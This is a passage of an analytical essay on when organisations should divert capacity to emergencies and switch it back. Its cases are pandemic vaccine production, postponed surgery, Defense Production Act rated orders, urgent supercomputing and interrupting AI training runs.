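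In 1976 the case for deciding separately on manufacturing and vaccination was even stronger. Delaying manufacturing would have lost several months, because the roosters needed to fertilize eggs for vaccine production were due for slaughter. Delaying vaccination would have lost little as long as no second outbreak appeared. Vaccination was also harder to reverse, since an injection can't be undone, while unused doses waste money.

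### The 2009 pandemic

The signal in 2009 was much stronger. Laboratories first detected a new H1N1 virus on 15 April, and ten days later the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern. Unlike the virus at Fort Dix, this one was spreading through chains of people. Nobody yet knew how severe it would be, whom it would affect most, or whether one dose of vaccine would be enough. Fineberg expected to learn much of this in the coming months from the southern hemisphere's winter, patients' ages and vaccine trials.

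WHO's working group did not recommend an immediate switch, as Scrip reported in *WHO does not want switch from seasonal to swine flu vaccine*. There were good reasons to wait in May. WHO chooses the strains for the northern winter at the end of February, so manufacturers were already producing that vaccine, and stopping to prepare for a pandemic that might prove mild would have left many orders unfilled. Stopping at the beginning of May would also have gained very little, because plants would have had nothing to produce. The two vaccine viruses that had passed safety tests reached manufacturers only by the end of the month.

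Waiting until the end of May therefore lost almost nothing, but each further week of delay meant fewer doses of pandemic vaccine. *The first influenza pandemic in the new millennium*, published in August 2009, put seasonal production that year at about 480 million doses and estimated that a full switch could yield at least one to two billion doses of pandemic vaccine a year, or about 20 to 40 million a week.

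Manufacturers took WHO's declaration of a pandemic on 11 June 2009 as the signal to switch to making pandemic vaccine. The declaration came eight weeks after the first detection, but only about two weeks after the vaccine viruses were ready, so it happened to be a convenient trigger. WHO's pandemic scale at the time measured how likely a pandemic was, and Fineberg criticized it for not measuring severity. A mild virus would have triggered the switch on the same day as a deadly one that spread equally well.

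Most of the remaining time went on steps that would have been needed even with an earlier order. Manufacturers had to find the right dose through trials in adults and children, and Rockman and colleagues (two of whom work for the vaccine maker Seqirus) report that this delayed large quantities until November or later. Many governments had stockpiled vaccine for an emergency, but it was for H5N1, the bird influenza they had expected. The first batches arrived after the pandemic had peaked and were much smaller than predicted, according to Avian Flu Diary's *Influenza Vaccine Response During The Start Of A Pandemic* (2019). A switch at the end of May would have brought them forward by two weeks at most, which would have helped some people but would not have delivered vaccine before the autumn wave.

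Countries without factories or supply contracts got vaccine last. In 2009, seven manufacturers made at least two thirds of the world's influenza vaccine. Today, about 80% of pandemic capacity is in high-income countries, which have less than a fifth of the world's people, and Africa has no production. WHO has since signed agreements under which manufacturers will donate part of their output in a pandemic or sell it at affordable prices. Sparrow and colleagues calculate that these agreements cover 11.3% of production, which they estimate would be 470 to 940 million doses in a year. Low- and middle-income countries have more than six billion people.

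The pandemic turned out to be comparatively mild, with an estimated 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in its first year. One dose proved enough for most people. In Sweden, some children developed narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder, after receiving a vaccine with one of the new adjuvants. As in 1976, a rare harm emerged only once the vaccine was in wide use, but this time the vaccine also protected people against a disease that was spreading.

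The emergency vaccine soon became routine. Longwoods reported that in October 2009, WHO's vaccine advisers considered whether manufacturers should include the pandemic strain in the southern hemisphere's 2010 seasonal vaccine or supply it separately. The virus had displaced the older H1N1 strain and still circulates every winter, so manufacturers never had to decide when to switch back to the old vaccine.

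### WHO's attempts to write a rule

WHO concluded that a pandemic may hit countries at different times and with different severity. One country may urgently need pandemic vaccine while another is still having a bad season of ordinary influenza, and both may depend on the same factory. From 2015 to 2017, WHO held three consultations with manufacturers, regulators, laboratories and health officials on how to decide when to switch production from seasonal to pandemic vaccine.

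In the first, participants worked through scenarios. According to the agenda, WHO's *Informal Consultation on Influenza Vaccine Response during the Start of a Pandemic* (2015), these were to differ in how the viruses were spreading, how severe the disease was, and how far seasonal production had advanced. The stage of production matters because the displaced doses are worth more just before seasonal production ends than just after, so the same signal can justify a switch in one month and not in another. In 1976 the warning came after the seasonal vaccine was finished, and in 2009 it came halfway through production.

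Participants at the 2016 meeting discussed the principles that could guide a decision and the evidence it would need, according to WHO's *Influenza vaccine response during the start of a pandemic* (2017). Zhang, Hirve and Kieny (2017), three WHO officials, wrote in *Seasonal vaccines* that the decision should follow a transparent process, but that the process would not work fully until WHO had identified the data required and removed bottlenecks in production.

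In 2017, participants drafted an operational framework under which WHO would recommend what the vaccine should contain and how countries should use it at the start of a pandemic. WHO would base the recommendation on a risk assessment and explain its criteria to everyone involved. Governments' plans should also distinguish four events: the declaration of an international emergency, the declaration of a pandemic, the recommendation to start making pandemic vaccine, and the arrival of the doses.

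This would separate the decision to declare a pandemic from the decision to start vaccine production, which the 2009 declaration had tied together. WHO could recommend production before declaring a pandemic, or declare a pandemic of a mild virus without recommending production. This is close to what Neustadt and Fineberg had asked for, with a separate decision for each step and stated grounds for making it. But the participants left the criteria, including any figures for spread or severity, to working groups, so a manufacturer would have known who was supposed to give the signal but not when to expect it.

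Three years later, Rockman and colleagues still found it unclear how a switch would happen. Of the 57 countries they counted with pandemic plans, 55 use WHO's declaration of a pandemic as their trigger, and only 13 can make their own vaccine. If WHO hesitates, those 13 governments will probably decide for themselves, and the 44 countries that rely on imports will have to accept the result. In its influenza strategy for 2019 to 2030, WHO promised to develop or update its guidance on switching. The 2023 capacity survey lists the timing and ease of the switch among the factors that could still reduce supply.

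There has been more progress in reducing the harm caused by delay. WHO's laboratories prepare vaccine viruses in advance for animal strains that might spread among people, which can save several weeks. If manufacturers also test such vaccines in people beforehand, Sparrow and colleagues estimate that the first doses could arrive up to 15 weeks sooner. None of this interrupts seasonal production for long, and it makes waiting the better choice in more cases. If preparation meant that a switch begun a month late prevented a loss of 90 instead of 60, waiting would be better at any probability below 50%, compared with 20% before.

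Governments now face this choice with the H5N1 strain that has spread through birds and mammals since 2020. *The Road to Readiness*, published in February 2026, counts more than 70 human infections linked to the outbreak, most of them mild and most from contact with infected dairy cattle in the United States. Governments have stockpiled some H5 vaccine, and seasonal plants could make more after a simple change of strain, according to *Highly pathogenic avian influenza H5N1*. A stockpile can still fail to match the virus that spreads, as in 2009, because a virus may change so much that a vaccine prepared for an earlier version gives little protection.

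## What displaced work costs, and when to switch back

Different people bear different parts of the cost of a switch, which the influenza examples treated as a single number. An organisation that counts only its own share may move capacity too readily or switch it back too late.

### Three costs

The organisation pays to convert capacity to the new work and again to convert it back. It also loses routine output throughout the move, including both changeovers, when the capacity is doing neither job. The harm to people who rely on that output depends on how long they can wait and whether they can get it elsewhere.

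Suppose a hospital needs two days to convert a ten-bed ward for infectious patients and two days to convert it back. If the ward treats infectious patients for two weeks, they gain 140 bed-days and other patients lose 180. If it treats them for only four days, they gain 40 and other patients lose 80. Shorter moves therefore displace more ordinary work for each unit of emergency work they make possible.

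The value of a cancelled operation to the patient already includes the suffering it would have relieved, so adding that suffering separately would count it twice. Lost fees need separate treatment, because the hospital loses them but the patient or insurer keeps the money. It also matters whether the work is lost or only delayed. A hip replacement moved from April to September still happens, but the patient is in pain for five more months.

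### The operations that hospitals postponed

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in many countries postponed most of their planned surgery. According to *A scoping review of the impact of COVID-19 pandemic on surgical practice*, this freed ordinary and intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients, saved protective equipment and reduced the risk of infection. Hospitals also moved operating-theatre staff to busier departments, as *Safe Elective Surgical Practice During COVID-19 Pandemic* describes. Surgical patients were especially vulnerable to the virus, so hospitals would have postponed some operations even with beds to spare, and moving capacity did not cause those delays.

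The best-known estimate comes from the COVIDSurg Collaborative, an international research group. It estimated that 28,404,603 operations, or about 72% of planned surgery, would be cancelled or postponed worldwide during the 12 weeks of peak disruption. This figure is a projection from a statistical model, not a count. Hospitals gave cancer patients some priority. *Global elective breast- and colorectal cancer surgery performance backlogs* cites the group's estimate that hospitals postponed 2.3 million of 6.1 million cancer operations, or 38%, while the range for other surgery, excluding obstetrics, was 71% to 87%.

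*Elective surgeries during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* warns that the projected global total could be far off, since the pandemic lasted much longer than 12 weeks. It cites a prediction that England and Wales alone would cancel at least 2.4 million operations by the end of 2021, more than six months of normal work. *The disruption of elective procedures due to COVID-19 in Brazil in 2020* compared monthly records from the public health system with the trend since 2008. It attributed a nine-month fall of 46%, or about 828,000 procedures (range 550,000 to 1.1 million), to the pandemic. This estimate is better evidence than the global projection because it is based on what hospitals did, although patients who stayed away also contributed to the fall.

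COVIDSurg projected that clearing the worldwide surgical backlog would take a median of 45 weeks if hospitals did 20% more surgery than before. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. Losing 72% of the work for 12 weeks leaves about 8.7 weeks of normal work undone, and a hospital that makes up 0.2 weeks of work each week needs about 43 weeks to catch up. *Single centre concept of 'cold site' elective surgery* reports a projection that clearing the United Kingdom's backlog would take at least 11 months and cost about £2 billion.

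The extra 20% is the weak point, because a hospital that was full before the pandemic may not have the beds or surgeons for it. With only 5% extra, it would need more than three years to clear the backlog. England's waiting list for planned hospital treatment grew from about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic to about 7.7 million in the autumn of 2023. The suspensions caused only part of that growth, alongside strikes, staff shortages and new demand, but the backlog clearly did not disappear within a year.

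Patients do most of their waiting after the emergency ends. If hospitals postpone operations at a steady rate for 12 weeks and then clear the backlog at a steady rate over 43, nearly four fifths of the total waiting time falls in the second period. The total grows with the square of the length of the suspension, because a longer suspension postpones more operations and the backlog then takes longer to clear. Extending the suspension from 12 weeks to 16 would increase the total by 78%. The last weeks of an emergency reallocation can therefore do much more harm than the first.

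Estimates of how many people died or became disabled because of the delays are much less certain than counts of postponed operations. A 2020 BMJ review by Timothy Hanna and colleagues linked each four-week delay in cancer surgery to a 6% to 8% higher risk of death. Multiplying this increase by the number of postponed operations would not give a reliable death toll, because surgeons tried to postpone the least urgent cases and some patients received other treatment while they waited. The harm from delaying hip and cataract surgery is mostly pain and lost independence, which death statistics do not include.

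### A model of when to convert beds

*Optimal Hospital Capacity Management During Demand Surges* (Parker, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues, 2024) builds these costs into a planning model. For each day, the model chooses which groups of beds a hospital should set aside for patients from a surge, such as a wave of COVID-19. Each group takes a given number of days to set up and another to convert back, and the model counts the cost of the group on those days even though its beds can't be used for surge patients.

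The plan must provide enough beds for every surge patient with the lowest total penalty. The program adds a penalty for each bed set aside, each group of beds, and each conversion. The researchers set these penalties after discussions with hospital staff, low for beds that the hospital could easily spare and higher for each further level. They do not estimate what happens to the other patients whose beds are taken. If staff underestimate the harm to those patients, the program will recommend taking too many beds.

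The program forecasts demand for each day with an upper and a lower limit. The plan has to work for any sequence of daily demand within those limits, unless that sequence would require an unusually large forecasting error or an implausible jump from one day to the next. Stricter protection against surprises means reserving more beds that may stay empty.

The team tested the program on five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC, using intensive-care data from the winter of 2021–22. One hospital reached 195% of the capacity it could comfortably give to COVID-19 patients, while another never exceeded 75%. Together, the hospitals peaked at 97%. Sending 32 of about 350 arriving patients to a different hospital would have cut the need for extra beds by nearly 90%. Before converting capacity, an organisation should therefore check whether it can send the urgent work to a place with room.

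The team calculated these savings retrospectively, using historical demand data. Its forecasts lagged behind demand during the fastest part of the wave, so hospitals planning in advance would probably have saved less.

### How a priority rating works

A hospital that converts a ward can at least see whom it has displaced, because those patients are on its own waiting list, but a government that orders a private factory to make something else may never find out who the factory's other customers were.

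The US Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president this power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that to use it, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship.

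Officials then place a "rated order", which FEMA, the US disaster agency, says must include a priority rating, quantities and delivery dates, the regulation that applies, and a contracting officer's signature. A business that normally sells the product must accept the order if it can meet the date, and must reschedule any unrated orders that would prevent it from delivering on time. It must also place rated orders with its own suppliers, who do the same with theirs, and so on down the supply chain. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

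An order rated DX comes before one rated DO, and both come before unrated orders. A DX rating needs approval from a senior official, such as the Secretary of Homeland Security. A higher rating displaces other work only as far as necessary. Microwave Journal's *Defense Priority Ratings* quotes an example from the regulations in which a factory has a DO order due on 2 June and receives a DX order due on 15 July. If the factory can deliver both on time, it doesn't have to change its schedule.

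A rated order has a kind of release condition, since it ends when the supplier delivers the stated quantity. But the government can place another order immediately.

Under the rules, the price the government pays also excludes the losses of customers whose work is displaced. The government buys on the supplier's usual terms, and the Act protects the supplier from claims for damages that result from complying. Displaced customers therefore cannot recover their losses from the supplier, and the official placing the order does not have to pay for them. Someone has to add these losses to the calculation deliberately.

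### The Tepezza shortage

Tepezza was then the only drug approved in the United States for thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes and double vision. Its owner, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on a contract manufacturer, Catalent, for the final stage of production. In December 2020, Horizon announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to give COVID-19 vaccine production priority at Catalent, and that Tepezza had lost production slots guaranteed by contract. The slots went to Moderna's vaccine, according to S&P Global (2021).

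CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months. One of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota, had received six of her eight doses, which are given three weeks apart. By the end of March, her sight was blurring again, her eyes had begun to bulge slightly and she had stopped driving on motorways. She had turned down substitutes such as steroids because of their side effects. Her case shows what an interruption can do, but we can't infer from one patient how common such harm was.

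Horizon's sales of Tepezza were $344 million in the last quarter of 2020. For the next quarter, Horizon Therapeutics (2021) reported $2.1 million, all of it an accounting adjustment for the previous year. If sales would otherwise have stayed level, the company lost about $340 million in sales that quarter. Its net loss of $123.4 million covers the whole company in a quarter when Horizon also bought another firm, so it doesn't measure the cost of the shortage.

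Some of the $340 million was recovered, because some patients resumed treatment later. Horizon Therapeutics recovered quickly, reporting Tepezza sales of $1.66 billion for 2021, about twice the 2020 figure. But a patient whose eyes got worse during the wait may not have recovered, so the company's accounts are a poor guide to the harm.

Supply resumed in April 2021 after the Food and Drug Administration allowed Horizon to make more vials in each production slot. Horizon also began arranging a second manufacturer. Both measures would have been more useful before the emergency, but a company has little reason to pay for them while it believes its slots are guaranteed.

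*Applying the Defense Production Act to Pharmaceuticals* (Smith, 2021) cites an investor's report that a few hours at the plant would have met demand for Tepezza. An investor is not a neutral source, and a few hours of filling vials may require much more time for cleaning and checks. But if the report is roughly right, officials could have avoided most of the harm by asking which displaced product had few users, no substitute and a short production run, then delaying the vaccine slightly to make it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages* relays a March 2021 report by the broadcaster NPR that vaccine orders were also causing shortages of some other drugs.

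The vaccine may still have been worth the disruption. Terry Smith, one of the doctors who developed Tepezza, told CIDRAP that he understood the government's decision. The criticism is that the government displaced more than it had to, since it could have given the vaccine priority and still left room for one small product.

### Why switching back needs its own threshold

Suppose a team's routine work is worth 10 units a week, each switch loses 4 units, and the organisation expects current conditions to last four weeks. Moving the team to emergency work worth v units a week gains 4 × (v − 10), which exceeds the switching loss only if v is above 11. Once the team has moved, returning it gains 4 × (10 − v) and again loses 4, so the organisation should do that only if v is below 9.

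The team should stay where it is while the value is between 9 and 11. An organisation that used 10 as its only threshold could switch every week as the value moved between 9.5 and 10.5, losing 4 each time for a gain of 0.5 a week.

Avinash Dixit worked out a general version of this in a 1989 article on when firms enter and leave a market. A firm that has paid to enter may stay after prices have dropped below the level that attracted it, because it would have to pay again to come back. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that persists after its cause has gone. Dixit found that uncertainty considerably widens the gap between the price at which firms enter and the price at which they leave, even when the cost of switching is small.

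Suppose that, in the example, the value of emergency work is equally likely to rise or fall by 4.5 after the first week, and then stays there for the other three weeks. The average is the same as before, but the organisation can now learn which way the value went by waiting a week. It should then move only if the value is above 13.5 and return only if it is below 6.5.

| Situation | Move when emergency work is worth more than | Return when it is worth less than |
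|---|---|---|
| Conditions steady for four weeks | 11 | 9 |
| Conditions steady for only two weeks | 12 | 8 |
| Value may rise or fall by 4.5 after a week | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Team has to return after four weeks in any case | 12 | 10 |
| Routine work has become worth 13, steady for four weeks | 14 | 12 |

If the team has to return after four weeks anyway, the organisation should count the losses from both switches before it moves the team. After the move, it will incur the loss from switching back whether the team returns today or later, so it gains nothing by keeping the team on emergency work worth less than 10.

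The last row matters most for long emergencies. As the backlog grows, routine work may become more valuable because waiting patients get sicker. If the value of routine work has risen to 13, the team should return to it when the value of emergency work drops below 12, even though that level would have justified moving the team to emergency work at the start. An organisation that writes down its release condition on the first day should therefore recalculate it as the backlog grows.

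Hospitals can express the two thresholds as occupancy. Parker and colleagues simulated a rule that opens the next level of COVID-19 beds when more than 90% of the existing ones are full, and closes it when occupancy falls below 70%. Their optimised plan used about 40% fewer beds. The rule doesn't include the number of beds each level adds. If a hospital with 91 patients in 100 beds opens 50 more, its occupancy falls to 61%, so it would have to close the new beds immediately unless it allowed for the number added.

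### Do emergency moves last too long?

The claim that emergency measures outlast the emergency, which people often make, is right only if capacity stays reassigned after its emergency use has fallen below the threshold for returning it. An organisation may have good reason to set that threshold lower than the original trigger, so keeping the capacity after the trigger has ceased to apply doesn't prove the claim.

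The Defense Production Act seems to be strong evidence that emergency powers can outlast the emergency they were created for. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since, or about one every 17 months. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime tool into a general way to subsidise favoured industries. President Biden used the Act for clean energy, and in April 2026 President Trump used its financing powers for natural gas infrastructure.

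Yet Congress also gave up much of the original Act quickly. Nicastro (2024) told a congressional committee that four of its seven parts lapsed in 1953. The powers over prices, wages and labour disputes ended on 30 April, and those to requisition property and control consumer credit on 30 June, about four weeks before the armistice in Korea. The surviving parts also have an expiry date, as the Act has had from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. Expiry dates can therefore end a power too early, as well as fail to end it.

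The Act's long life supports Grabow's point about the growth of presidential power, but it is weak evidence that the government keeps factories on emergency work after a crisis ends. Renewing the Act doesn't displace any orders until an official uses its powers, and having those powers ready may shorten the lead time in the next crisis.

The evidence on capacity itself is mixed. The Webb telescope kept observing asteroid 2024 YR4 after the need had passed, but only for a few hours. Tepezza became available again while the vaccination campaign was still under way. Aviva Mattingly and colleagues found in 2021 that surgery in US hospitals fell by nearly half during the first COVID-19 shutdown, but soon returned to about its 2019 level and stayed close to it during the much larger wave of the following winter.

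Hospitals had strong reasons to resume planned surgery, since it earns them money and their patients were asking for it. Horizon had a similar incentive to work around its shortage. Capacity may be more likely to stay in emergency use when the people who lose by it are scattered or do not know what they are missing. These cases fit that explanation but are too few to establish it.

Congress has considered a tighter condition for rated orders. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031 and allow the president to use the priority power only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap law signed that month extended the government's defence production powers again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new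 CR signed by Trump* (2026). Requiring a declaration would make it harder to start a reallocation without an emergency, but it would do less to end a reallocation, because the government could keep placing rated orders until somebody ended the declaration.

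## Interrupting, reordering and reserving work on shared systems

Supercomputer centres also displace routine work in emergencies. The many researchers who share each machine submit jobs to a queue, and a program called a scheduler starts each job when enough processors are free, sometimes days later. A forecast of where a hurricane will flood the coast would be useless by then, so in the 2000s several American centres worked out how an urgent job could get ahead of the others and who could approve this.

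### SPRUCE

The best-documented system is the Special PRiority and Urgent Computing Environment (SPRUCE), which its developers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago demonstrated in 2006. It ran at five sites of the TeraGrid, a network of American research supercomputers, according to Argonne's *New Computer Software Enables Rapid Response to Time-critical Emergencies*.

To run urgent jobs, users needed a token, which was a 16-character code. In *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing*, Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues say they copied the idea from the cards that let hospital and fire officials make priority phone calls when a disaster has jammed the lines. The administrator who issued a token decided in advance which machines it covered, how urgent its jobs could be, how long a session would last, when the token would expire, and whom the system would notify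 when somebody used it.

The leader of each scientific team chose a few senior members as "first responders". When a warning came, one of them judged whether it justified urgent computing and, if so, entered the code on a website. This opened a session in which named colleagues could submit urgent jobs. Software could also open a session, for example when it received an official storm warning.

A first responder could pass the code to someone else electronically or on a printed card. The designers considered digital certificates and signed files, but feared that anything complicated would delay the response. A stolen code was of limited use because every user still needed an ordinary account on the machine. Administrators could also see who had used a code and revoke it, for example if a scientist with permission to forecast floods used it to meet a paper deadline.

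In *SPRUCE*, Beckman, Nadella and colleagues expected emergency sessions to last between 4 and 24 hours. Sessions ended automatically. Jobs already running could then finish, but the team needed another token to submit more.

Each centre decided for itself what an urgent job could do to the jobs already running. The designers described four possibilities.

| Response | Delay before the urgent job starts | Effect on running jobs |
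|---|---|---|
| Run the urgent job next | Hours or even days | They finish normally |
| Suspend running jobs | Almost none | They stay in memory and resume later, but some fail and a crash destroys them |
| Save running jobs, then stop them | 30 minutes or more on machines with large memories | They resume from the saved state |
| Kill running jobs | Often several minutes | They lose all unsaved work |

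Beckman and colleagues recommended that every centre adopt the first response, because it does not harm running jobs. In the earliest version of SPRUCE, all three urgency levels (yellow, orange and red) triggered this response. Later, on one machine at Chicago and Argonne, yellow jobs got higher priority, orange jobs got the next free place, and red jobs could pre-empt others.

Users of that machine paid only 90% of the normal rate because an urgent job might kill theirs. If a user loses one hour of computing per interruption, this discount covers the loss as long as interruptions happen less than once every ten hours, but it doesn't compensate for the delay. The designers were therefore considering a coupon that would put a killed job back at the top of the queue, so that its owner would wait no longer than the urgent job took. Customers who lose their place to a rated order under the Defense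 Production Act get nothing comparable.

The designers also wanted practice drills, because nobody has time in an emergency to adapt a program to an unfamiliar machine. They proposed keeping urgent programs in "warm standby". A team would finish and test its program on a particular machine, then run it there regularly. A log would record the date of the last successful test and how often the program had worked.

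Drills take machine time, and nobody had settled whose allowance that time should come from. Funding agencies judged centres largely by how busy their machines were, so both drills and real emergencies made a centre look worse. An AI company that judges its infrastructure team by how busy its chips are gives that team the same reason not to prepare for emergencies.

### Earthquakes, tornadoes and hurricanes

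The San Diego Supercomputer Center set up a separate 256-processor machine, the OnDemand cluster, for urgent jobs. The center's *Supercomputing On Demand* (2007) describes how the cluster was used for earthquakes in Southern California. Tremors above magnitude 3.5 happened once or twice a month, and each one automatically started a simulation. The scheduler interrupted ordinary jobs to make room for it. The seismologist Jeroen Tromp expected each simulation to need 144 processors for about 28 minutes. He used the results to make films of the ground motion for the news media and the public, and the cluster cut the time he needed from about 45 minutes to 30.

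Two earthquakes a month would take 134 processor-hours. If the centre had reserved 144 processors for them, those processors would have been idle more than 99.8% of the time. *On-Demand Supercomputing for Emergencies* (Wilkins-Diehr and Mirman) explains that, between emergencies, the cluster instead ran calculations that could be stopped at any moment. A false alarm therefore wasted only 67 processor-hours and whatever work the interrupted jobs lost.

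The centre later also offered urgent access on a larger shared machine. In *Implementations of Urgent Computing on Production HPC Systems*, Choi, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2012) report that real disasters had triggered urgent processing at San Diego, and that users of its Trestles machine could reserve capacity on demand.

Storm forecasters used SPRUCE in May and June 2007. The LEAD project, which ran weather models on the TeraGrid, received a limited number of tokens for the tornado season. Its software activated a token when the National Weather Service published a suitable warning.

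That spring, LEAD also launched more than 1,000 forecasts automatically at a centre in Illinois, in response to official storm bulletins. Wilhelmson, Jewett and colleagues (2008), in *LEAD*, concluded that reserving a fixed part of a machine doesn't work well for storm forecasts, because the reserved part is too small on busy days and wasted on calm ones.

Many of these forecasts failed for technical reasons. Droegemeier, Alameda and colleagues list 1,015 runs in *Linked Environments for Atmospheric Discovery (LEAD)*, of which 637 succeeded and 326 failed. Operators cancelled most of the rest. The causes of the failures included faulty hardware, interrupted data transfers and programs that did not report their own errors. Priority access is of limited use if a third of the urgent jobs then fail, which is a good argument for drills.

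In 2008, a forecast run on Ranger, a shared supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, contributed to the evacuation of a city. The National Science Foundation had asked the center to give government hurricane researchers on-demand access to Ranger, then the most powerful supercomputer for open research. According to insideHPC's *TACC's Ranger and Hurricane Research* (2008), the new hurricane models could take up to two thirds of the machine for several hours.

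Ranger also supported work on a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. The University of Texas at Austin's *With Hurricane Ike, Researchers Develop Next-Generation Forecasts to Safeguard Coastal Communities* (2008) reports that Louisiana used the model's forecast for Hurricane Gustav when it ordered the evacuation of New Orleans and the state's southern coast. Early results suggested the forecast was accurate to within about a foot. The forecast for Hurricane Ike soon afterwards seemed less accurate at first, but the model did well when the researchers reran it after the storm.

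Such access has since become almost routine. *Hurricane Simulations in High Gear* (Salazar, 2025) describes how surge forecasters use the Texas centre's machines around the clock during hurricane season, with priority access and extra computers for major storms. Official guidance on a storm's path changes every six hours, so a forecast delayed a day in the queue would be four updates out of date.

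### What the Oak Ridge tests found

In *Evaluating HPC Scheduling Strategies for Urgent Workloads*, Maheshwari, Borch and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a controlled comparison of how different scheduling rules affect urgent and ordinary jobs. They first examined four simulators and found that none could represent urgent jobs well enough. They then used a real test cluster shortly before it went into service, running Slurm, a widely used scheduler. The main part of the cluster had 20 nodes, which are separate computers that can work together on one job.

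The jobs were artificial and did almost no computing, but they occupied their nodes as real ones would. The researchers used two of their nine set-ups for calibration. In each of the other seven, 20 invented users submitted 20 jobs each at random intervals. Between 5% and 10% of the jobs were urgent in six of those seven set-ups. The table shows the average waits in six of the set-ups and the work lost when jobs were stopped.

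| Rule and workload | Wait for urgent jobs | Wait for other jobs | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent jobs | – | 153 minutes | none |
| Urgent jobs run next | 4.5 minutes | 207 minutes | none |
| Pre-emption, stopped jobs cancelled | 1.5 minutes | 198 minutes | 258 node-minutes |
| Pre-emption, stopped jobs return to the queue | 5.6 minutes | 221 minutes | at most about 117 node-minutes |
| Pre-emption with jobs of 1 to 2 minutes, stopped jobs cancelled | 0.2 minutes | 84 minutes | 66 node-minutes |
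| Pre-emption with jobs of 8 to 9 minutes, stopped jobs cancelled | 49 minutes | 559 minutes | 78 node-minutes |

Running urgent jobs next worked surprisingly well. They waited less than five minutes on average, and nobody lost any work. Cancelling running jobs to make room saved another three minutes per urgent job, but lost roughly 6 to 13 node-minutes of work for each one. This small advantage may be partly chance, because the jobs differed randomly between set-ups. When the stopped jobs were returned to the queue instead of cancelled, urgent jobs waited slightly longer than they did without pre-emption.

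This result depends on the jobs being short. No job in the first four set-ups could run for more than 15 minutes, so places became free all the time. On a machine full of jobs that take days, the next free place may be days away. An urgent job could wait months for a large AI training run to finish, so the only real choices are to interrupt the run or find chips elsewhere.

In the last set-up, the average wait was 49 minutes even with pre-emption, because urgent jobs filled the whole cluster for the first 150 minutes and had to wait for one another. A company would have the same problem if every team could call its work urgent.

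Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that no fixed setting can give urgent jobs a quick start, use the machine efficiently and treat all users fairly. The best rule depends on how long the jobs are and whether urgent ones arrive together. They recommend interrupting running jobs for urgent jobs shorter than 15 minutes, and giving urgent jobs longer than an hour the next free place. They would protect large production runs from interruption.

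That advice puts too much weight on the length of the urgent job. The work lost depends on how long the interrupted job has run since it last saved its state, not on how long the urgent job then runs. In the tests, which left out saving, each stopped job had done about 3 node-minutes of work on average when jobs were short, and about 16 when they were long. The researchers note that saving would reduce the waste.

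### The price of an interruption

Suppose a training run on 10,000 chips saves its state every hour. An interruption at a random moment comes, on average, half an hour after the last save, so the run loses about 5,000 chip-hours of work. If restarting takes 15 minutes, the chips sit idle for another 2,500 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the 7,500 lost chip-hours cost $22,500. In general, a run on N chips that saves every T hours and takes R hours to restart loses an average of N × (T/2 + R) chip-hours per interruption.

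An operator who can wait a few minutes can reduce this loss by saving the run first. If saving takes five minutes, the run loses about 830 chip-hours instead of 5,000, plus the same 2,500 for the restart.

Large training runs already have to cope with frequent stops. Meta reported in 2024 that a run for its Llama 3 model, on about 16,000 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Only 47 of these stops were planned, and faulty hardware caused many of the others. One more stop for an emergency would hardly matter, so an engineer who says that a run like this can't be interrupted is probably worried about the schedule.

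The schedule is a legitimate concern, since a long interruption mainly displaces other work. If testers take the 10,000 chips for a day, they displace 240,000 chip-hours of work, and the interruption itself wastes only about 3% more. The same is true when a company pauses training for days or weeks, as OpenAI did in 2026. But if the testers need the chips for only half an hour, they use 5,000 chip-hours and waste 7,500. Short moves waste the largest share of capacity, as with the converted hospital ward, so testers should collect small requests and run them together.

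Taking only some of a large training run's chips may do little to reduce the lost work, because the chips constantly exchange results and removing a few usually stops all of them. If testers take 1,000 of a run's 10,000 chips, the run still loses about 7,500 chip-hours, and its operators have to restart it on the remaining 9,000. If the testers instead stop ten separate experiments on 100 chips each, which save their progress and restart in the same way, the experiments lose only 750 chip-hours in total. Unless the training run is itself the suspected danger, a company that needs a modest number of chips should look for them among small, independent jobs.

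### Reordering repairs and reserving a lane

An organisation can also let running work finish and change what starts next, or reserve part of its capacity for urgent work. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, compares these two methods using public records of software repair. The main data are 2,000 reports from Apache, whose volunteers maintain widely used open-source programs; 2,000 from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser; and 163 records of security flaws from the software company Red Hat.

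The records show that labelling a repair as urgent doesn't always make it happen sooner. Given one fast and one slow repair picked at random, the severity labels identify the fast one about 79% of the time at Red Hat, 64% at Mozilla and 50.5% at Apache, which is no better than chance. Red Hat has the most formal process, which may explain the difference, but the organisations also differ in many other ways.

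Stucke then replayed the Apache and Mozilla records with the most severe items first, keeping the capacity of each owner (a project or component with its own queue) the same. Critical items would have left the queue an estimated 227 days sooner at Apache and 59 days sooner at Mozilla. The study has no such replay for Red Hat, where reordering would probably help less because severe flaws already get faster treatment.

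The replay assumes that an owner can switch effort freely from one item to another, and nobody has tried the new order in practice. The gain also comes from making less severe items wait longer. Stucke estimates that about 94% of Apache's items joined queues in which new work arrived at least as fast as people finished the old. Reordering such a queue changes which items wait but doesn't shorten the backlog.

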